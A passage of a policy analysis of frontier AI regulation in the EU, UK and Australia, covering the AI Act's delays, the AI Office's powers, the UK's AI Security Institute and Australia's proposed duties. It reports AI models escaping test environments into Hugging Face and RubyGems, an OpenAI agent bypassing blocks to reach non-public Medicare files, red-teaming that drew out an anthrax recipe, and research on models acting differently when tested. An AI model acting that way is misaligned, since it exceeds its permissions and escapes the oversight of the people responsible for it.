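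Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to prove that it does. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission used to have the power to formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU. A law adopted in July 2026 removed that power, so refusing to sign now carries less risk. The official reason, given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need such approval.

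### The companies in the standards committees

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, depend on technical standards instead of a code. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, and a standard spells out how to measure that. A company that follows a standard accepted by the Commission can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. It may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

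In 2023 the Commission asked two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. A joint committee of experts sent by national standards organisations writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies, several of them for large American technology firms. It complained that the Act's protection of fundamental rights would depend on texts written largely by the regulated industry, in meetings closed to the public.

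CEN and CENELEC describe their procedure as open and based on consensus, and national delegations, not individual companies, vote on the final text. The Commission can also refuse a standard that falls short of the Act. Industry argues that engineers who build AI systems know which measurements work, and that few other people have employers willing to pay for years of meetings. The second point helps explain industry's majority on the committee but does less to justify it. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they have far fewer people to send, and the Commission checks the standard only after the committee has made most of the technical choices.

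The count doesn't measure how the members behaved, since a corporate majority could write demanding standards and a single determined company could weaken one. The committee also missed its deadline, which gave companies an argument for delaying the law itself. Deliberate stalling by company engineers for that purpose came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and many companies wanted the standards early because complying without them costs more. The committee also had to get many countries to agree on subjects that technical standards had rarely covered, such as harm to fundamental rights.

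### "Stop the clock" and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 company leaders, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Their open letter covered the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the next day that there would be no pause. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also opposed a delay and insisted that the standards be ready on time, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

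On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wrote that late standards and the late appointment of national authorities would raise costs and slow innovation, so it wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards.

| Rules | Original start | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
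|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

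The companies got a delay of 16 months for one group of high-risk rules and 12 months for the other, instead of two years, and nothing on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council also replaced the flexible start with fixed dates. Fixed dates gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start if the standards arrived sooner. They also removed an incentive for companies with employees on the standards committees to slow the work, which would have prolonged the delay under the Commission's version.

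The official reason is at least partly true. The standards were late, and governments, rather than companies, were to blame for some of the trouble. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement. There was also a broader campaign, with ten such simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to a Council press release published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. European leaders had asked for the packages because they thought regulation was holding back the economy, so the AI Act might have come under review even without a letter from industry.

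The same law also permanently exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. Late standards do not explain this change, since they could have justified only a temporary delay. The reason given in the recitals for the exemption is the need to simplify overlapping laws. Engineering companies, which employ a great many people in Germany and Italy, had wanted it. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028, and how much the public loses depends on how faithfully it does so.

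Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while the liberal Renew group and several groups on the right thought the simplification did not go far enough. The companies that wanted a lighter Act also had to accept the law's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which lawmakers added after a scandal over xAI's Grok.

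### Pressure from Washington

Pressure from the US government is the main rival explanation for the delay. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. In August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Five days after the Commission published the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that a deal on steel tariffs would depend on changes to their digital rules. That meeting came too late to influence the proposal, but the earlier threats could have contributed to it.

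American pressure does not explain the details of the delay well, though. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, started on time. The Commission also published the Code that Washington had opposed. It postponed the high-risk rules, which affect American software companies but also thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. If the Commission had mainly been trying to satisfy Trump, it would more likely have postponed the general-purpose duties instead.

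European companies and their governments therefore better explain what the EU chose to delay, and the missing standards gave them a respectable argument. Washington probably made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. It is doubtful that this amounts to regulatory capture. People who apply for jobs or loans must wait longer for protection, but requirements that nobody yet knew how to measure might have protected them badly.

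### What the AI Office can do

The delay left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. Christoph describes them as a series of steps:

1. The office can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91).
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer must give them access, including to source code if necessary (Article 92).
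3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation. An EU implementing law in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how evaluators get access to a model and how a company can defend itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

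Unlike CAISI, the American testing body, the AI Office can examine a model without the company's permission, but it does not approve models before release. A developer under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the case. EU competition authorities settle many cases this way. Settling can be faster than a lawsuit, but it lets the company help write the remedy.

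The office's staff is small for these tasks. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 people, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that another 38 were joining, but according to Soares the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Omnibus added to the office's work by making it responsible for many AI products built on a developer's own model and for AI inside the largest online platforms. The law says that the Commission "should" provide adequate staff and money, which does not guarantee either.

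A scientific panel of 60 independent experts partly makes up for this. The European Commission's list of members includes Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which assesses OpenAI's models under an agreement with the company. Most experts on frontier models have ties to developers, but the panel's members publish declarations of interest.

### The first requests and the escaped models

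The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026. It sent developers a "simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The questions covered security, testing by outsiders and how companies monitor models after release.

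The requests followed the summer's accidents, in which models from several developers broke out of their tests. Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over particular incidents.

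By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these intrusions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

It is not yet certain whether the Act covers the incidents. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies to them. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is a product law, built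 around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that escapes during a test can harm people in Europe before anyone sells it there. But a court might give more weight to the exemption's wording. If the companies won, they would avoid responsibility because of how lawmakers drafted the Act, without having lobbied the AI Office.

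One possible breach, a failure to report an incident, may be easier to establish. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file an incident report that the Act required. The Code, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI might argue that a penalty would be retroactive.

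By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model under these powers. Four months is a short time for a European investigation. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, within months of that law taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission may also be cautious for political reasons. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". That threat came too late to affect the Omnibus, but a fine against OpenAI would invite a similar threat.

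## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the promised AI bill

The British government, unlike the European Commission, cannot require a developer to provide a frontier model for examination. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the world's largest government bodies for testing advanced AI, which examines models that developers voluntarily provide. Labour promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on those developers. In early December 2026 there was still no government bill on frontier models before Parliament, and the business secretary was arguing that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed a law.

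### A meeting in Downing Street and a manifesto promise

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of three developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports Sunak's recollection that the three described progress so fast it surprised even them. He announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a week after saying that Britain would not rush to regulate AI.

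Sunak's account describes what Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting, since the companies helped to decide what the government worried about. It does not show that they chose the government's response. A testing body without powers suits developers better than a regulator does, but few officials anywhere understood frontier models in 2023, so it was also sensible to build expertise before writing rules.

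Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Before he became technology secretary, Peter Kyle had said that Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In November 2024 he said he planned to legislate the following year and to make AISI more independent of ministers, but Parliament has not enacted any of these proposals.

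### What developers give AISI, and what they keep

The government has backed AISI with £360 million, according to The New York Times. That sum probably covers several years, because the Associated Press compares AISI's funding with the US testing body's $10 million a year in a way that implies AISI gets about $80 million a year. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

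Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion when the newspaper interviewed him. The sale removed his financial interest in what the testers find. A conflict of interest is harder to remove for a young researcher who may want a job at a developer in two years.

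AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on models, sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for making anthrax at home. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It tells the companies about the gaps, and they try to fix them and report back.

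But AISI has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. It publishes some of its research and shares the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe. That precaution is reasonable, but it means the public can't tell which company had the problem or whether the company has fixed it.

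AISI also does joint research with Google DeepMind under a memorandum the two recently expanded. AISI's scientists can learn things from this work that they would not learn by prompting a finished model. The collaboration also gives the institute more to lose if the relationship deteriorates.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

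Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe its model as extraordinarily capable, so a test by people with no stake in the model was better evidence than another statement from Anthropic. The EU already had a law on general-purpose models, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. AISI had no such law behind it, but its staff could run the test and its record made Anthropic willing to let them. The government then used what it learned when AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on preparing for frontier AI.

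The weakness of the arrangement became clear two months later. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of these methods could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but replied that AISI had tested both models, that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

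A power to block releases would be hard to design. AISI finds serious gaps in every leading model, so a rule against releasing any model with a known gap would stop them all, and Parliament would have to define how bad a gap must be. But the UK government had no means of acting on even the worst finding, while the US government did. Another peer said that the Trump administration had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen, and the minister confirmed that both models were by then unavailable worldwide.

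### Six weeks without assured access

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

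Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI did, "because they're American companies". It is unclear whether Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for that reason or for reasons of its own.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that weeks of talks with developers and the US government had preserved AISI's access. Its scientists were already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

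A British law would have strengthened ministers' position in those talks, but it probably would not have secured access to the models. If Parliament had required AISI to test every frontier model before its British launch, and the US government had told Anthropic not to share one, Anthropic would presumably have obeyed the US government and launched the model later in Britain, or not at all.

### Where the bill stands

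Ministers have not formally withdrawn the 2024 promise, but they have made it steadily vaguer. In February, Holmes (2026) complained in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that the government had published neither a draft nor a consultation, although ministers had indicated that frontier AI might need targeted legislation. In September, ministers declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI and said they were "exploring" narrower action, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) assured Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the "full range of potential interventions" was still being considered.

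The minister defended this position most fully in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but argued that expert institutions matter more than laws. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The history is a good argument for AISI, but it also supports his critics, because Parliament created the inspectorate by statute and gave inspectors the power to enter mills, whereas AISI depends on companies to grant it access.

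In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed what is missing. The EU or California has at least partly filled some of these gaps.

| Power or duty | United Kingdom | EU | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can obtain a model for testing | Only by agreement | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation before release | Voluntary | In the Code of Practice, with exceptions | No |
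| Frontier developers must report serious incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government can stop a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. He had just received a letter in which AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on these guardrails next year in a "Manchester Compact". The announcement did not include a British frontier AI law.

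It did include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. That bill would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water improve their security and report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Narayan said in October that ministers might extend it to near misses and loss of control. As described so far, though, the bill would mostly require the potential victims of a dangerous model to protect themselves, and would require little of the company that trained it.

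A week after Burnham's speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the core of the original promise. He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty because Britain might lose "access to the frontier models", Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. In the same interview, quoted in Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

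### Why the promise faded

The best-supported explanation for the bill's delay is that ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington. British newspapers reported this motive in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, when ministers were still guessing how his administration might react. By October 2026 they had seen the administration interrupt AISI's access even though no British law had provoked it, which makes Reynolds's fear easier to understand.

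His argument is stronger against some duties than others. Compulsory testing could delay a launch, and because Britain is a smaller market than the EU, a developer might well launch there last. But a company seems unlikely to abandon British customers over a duty to report serious incidents, since it already has to report them in California and the EU. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had also just called for testing before release to become the norm, so the security services did not obviously favour the status quo.

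Investment is a plausible second reason, but there is less evidence for it. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain over four years, and other American companies also promised investments. There is no public evidence that any of them required Britain to drop the bill in return, and the delays had begun months earlier. However, a minister who wants a data centre may avoid a strict law without being asked, as Groll and O'Halloran's model would predict.

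Copyright helps to explain the delay in 2025. The government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians and film-makers were furious, and the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose what they had used. Ministers then talked of dealing with copyright and safety in one larger bill, which tied a fairly short set of duties for a few companies to this dispute. They chose to combine the two, since a law on testing does not need to settle who pays musicians. Copyright also does not explain Reynolds's objection, which would apply equally to a bill that left copyright out.

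The promise of an AI bill was already two years old when Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his reorganisation of government probably delayed the bill further. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology across several departments. He abolished the technology department, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been assigned a new home, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

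Direct lobbying against the bill is harder to find. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham even told MPs that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, had said "intervention is needed". As in Washington, such a general request does not show whether the same company would support a particular clause.

### Tester, customer and promoter

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which had just attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit. The institute's work probably changed less than its name. AISI had studied weapons and hacking from the start, and since the renaming it has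 published research on how chatbots change people's political opinions and studied whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its products in public services. In July 2025, Google Cloud agreed to help replace old government computer systems and train civil servants. The same month, OpenAI agreed to explore public-sector uses of its models and investment in British data centres. It also promised to share more technical information with AISI, so a single document covered sales, investment and safety research. Microsoft already had a five-year pricing agreement with the public sector. The government now also invests in British AI companies, some of which develop models, through a £500 million fund.

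Ministers answer that testing and buying are separate. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding and do not guarantee either company a contract, and other companies can seek similar terms. Narayan told Parliament that Britain needs its own experts because it "cannot rely solely on the companies". The government's position as a large customer could also help AISI. If the health service refused to buy models AISI had not examined, developers would have a reason to cooperate even without a new law.

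Nothing AISI has published suggests that it has gone easy on a supplier. It has broken the safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and its letter to Burnham did not read like industry promotion. But outsiders cannot check the findings it keeps private. The conflict matters more for the ministers above AISI, who want early access, investment and cheaper public services from the same few companies they promised to regulate. Reynolds treats that dependence as a reason not to legislate when he argues that Britain cannot risk its access to frontier models.

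People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford advised the prime minister on AI, wrote the government's plan for using AI to increase growth, and chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, but did not accuse Clifford of passing any on. Even if he stepped back from particular ARIA decisions, he would still know how ministers think about AI and which arguments persuade them.

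MPs, too, have had to depend on a company's goodwill. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by the evaluator METR on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify.

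### Sector regulators and the pressure for growth

Britain relies on sector-based AI oversight, according to Reynolds (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). The approach dates from a 2023 policy paper in which Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to lending, for example, and the Information Commissioner to personal data. The government gave regulators no new powers, because it thought those who know an industry can judge its risks better than a central AI regulator could.

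These bodies can investigate and fine companies, which AISI cannot, but they mostly supervise the businesses that use a model. A financial regulator can ask a bank why it trusted a chatbot, but it has no obvious authority over how OpenAI trained the chatbot or what happened during a test in California. That left no regulator with obvious authority over the summer's escapes from test environments. Mistral argued for a similar division of work in Brussels in 2023.

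The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many of the same regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and in 2024 ministers extended this duty to Ofcom, which enforces online safety law. The duty does not let regulators ignore dangers, but it gives companies a respectable argument against rules that look expensive. The government strengthened that argument in December 2024 by asking regulators to propose ways to help the economy grow.

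In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Reynolds, who was business secretary then too, wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth. The CMA can examine the deals that tie AI developers to their largest investors, although it does not regulate AI safety. Six weeks after Gurr arrived, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

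The timing looks bad, but the CMA had reached a similar decision about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024, under Bokkerink, and it continued to act against large technology companies under Gurr. In July 2025 an independent CMA panel recommended that the authority consider special rules for the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Amazon, Gurr's former employer. In October the CMA designated Google as a company whose power over online search justifies such rules. Ministers said openly that they wanted a change of direction, and their hopes for growth explain the appointment without any request from Amazon.

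## Australia's dropped guardrails and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Britain never published its AI bill. Australia's government got further. In 2024 it proposed ten binding duties and asked the public how to enact them, but a year later it chose to rely on existing regulators and a new testing body. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 and kept it. Australia buys most of its advanced AI from American companies, whereas several South Korean companies train large models, partly with public money. Australia still chose the less strict approach, even though foreign companies would have borne much of the cost of regulation there.

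### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) called existing regulation "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. In an earlier consultation, most submissions had said that voluntary principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. Organisations that developed or used AI in those settings would have to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes someone accountable for following the rules
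2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards
5. let a human intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output
7. give people a way to challenge a decision
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify that they comply.

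The department was also considering whether to apply the duties to general-purpose models. It offered three ways to make the duties law: amending the rules for each sector, passing a framework law that would change several existing statutes, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy. Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that businesses could start immediately with a matching voluntary standard.

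### What businesses and the Productivity Commission wanted

*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the consultation lasted four weeks and that the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October 2024. Business was divided. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a trade body for technology companies, had taken part in the government's expert group on the guardrails, and in September it urged ministers to adopt them before the next election (AIIA, 2024). A month later, its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (AIIA, 2024) supported clear, risk-based rules but asked for enough flexibility to encourage innovation.

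The software company Atlassian and Australia's four largest banks opposed a standalone AI Act. They did not necessarily oppose the guardrails, which the government could have added to existing laws. Human rights groups, media companies and many universities wanted an Act like the EU's. ACCAN, which represents phone and internet customers, also supported mandatory rules for the whole economy in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings*.

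The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, also made a submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). In August 2025 it advised ministers to pause the guardrails until they had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law, and to pass AI-specific laws only as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The commission does not represent companies, so its advice is better evidence of a real policy argument than a bank's submission would be. But its job is to find ways to raise productivity, and what a rule costs businesses is easier to estimate than the harm it prevents.

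### The plan of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan. The plan would rely on existing laws and try to attract data centre investment, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). The department that had called the regulatory system unfit for AI now called it "robust". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field, so the medicines regulator would cover medical software and the financial regulators banks and insurers.

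Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted, but the result matches only some of the requests business made.

| Request | Who made it | Did the government agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the guardrails before the 2025 election | AIIA | No |
| Avoid a standalone AI Act | Atlassian and the four largest banks | Yes |
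| Make rules mandatory across the economy | ACCAN | No |
| Pause the guardrails | Productivity Commission | Yes |
| Create a safety institute | Business Council of Australia, among others | Yes |
| Let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission | Technology companies | No |

In October 2025, the Australian government refused to create a copyright exception that technology companies were lobbying hard for and the Productivity Commission had suggested considering. Australian musicians, authors and news publishers had fought the exception. The guardrails had supporters too, but the guardrails would mostly have protected people who did not yet know that an AI system might reject their loan or job application, and such people are hard to organise.

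Besides the lobbying, the ministers and the international picture had changed since 2024. Ed Husic, the minister who proposed the guardrails, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election, and the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, was less committed to them. The case for the guardrails had also rested partly on keeping up with other countries. The 2024 paper cited the EU's AI Act, a bill before Canada's parliament and Britain's plan for one. By December 2025 the Canadian bill had lapsed, Britain had introduced nothing, and the European Commission had just proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. Australian companies could then argue that binding rules would put them out of step with their competitors, much the same argument the government had used for regulating a year earlier.

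Company pressure probably made it easier for the Australian government to drop the guardrails, but the public record does not show that this pressure was decisive. The Productivity Commission's advice and the change of minister might have been enough without it.

### A small institute

The plan offered an AI Safety Institute, housed in the industry department, instead of the guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, put its funding at A$30 million, or about US$20 million. Even if the government spent it all in one year, that would be only about a quarter of the British institute's annual funding.

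The Australian institute tests models, studies the harm they do and advises regulators, but the plan gave it no power to demand a model or punish a company. Business groups had reason to welcome this. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reports that the Business Council had called for such an institute before the government announced it. Scientists and safety campaigners had also called for one, so it was hardly a concession to industry.

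In the first half of 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian government, agreeing to share findings about its models' abilities and risks with the institute and to take part in joint evaluations. In May the institute also agreed to exchange research and staff with its British counterpart, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). The British agreement may be more useful, because the British testers have already examined models from several developers and do not sell models themselves.

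### The return to binding rules

In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The approach changed in July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards. Baker McKenzie, in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), expected these to impose significant requirements on large data centres. Ministers also promised a "digital duty of care", which the Attorney-General's Department said would make AI companies responsible for designing for safety.

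A new Office of AI would design and legislate the standards and also "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Having both tasks gives the office a reason to avoid conditions that would drive developers away. The department's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), warned that the country "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". Albanese similarly said that legislating for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether".

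The proposed standards would still have imposed costs. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that data centres of 30 megawatts or more would have to pay for enough new renewable electricity to match their use, and cut consumption when the grid was under strain. Companies training large models in Australia would have to meet security requirements and report certain incidents. Companies that trained their models elsewhere and only sold them to Australians would not have faced those training requirements.

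That gap became obvious within weeks. On 24 September, Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it bypassed the website's blocks and reached files that were not public (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The government said the agent obtained no personal details and the data has since become public. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

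On 10 November the government proposed six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, wherever they train their models:

- secure their models during development and deployment
- manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish a safety and security framework
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" and that the safety institute would assess the models. A government review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the measures as a response to the Medicare incident. The incident explains their reach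 and urgency, but the move towards binding standards had begun in July, before the government knew of the incident.

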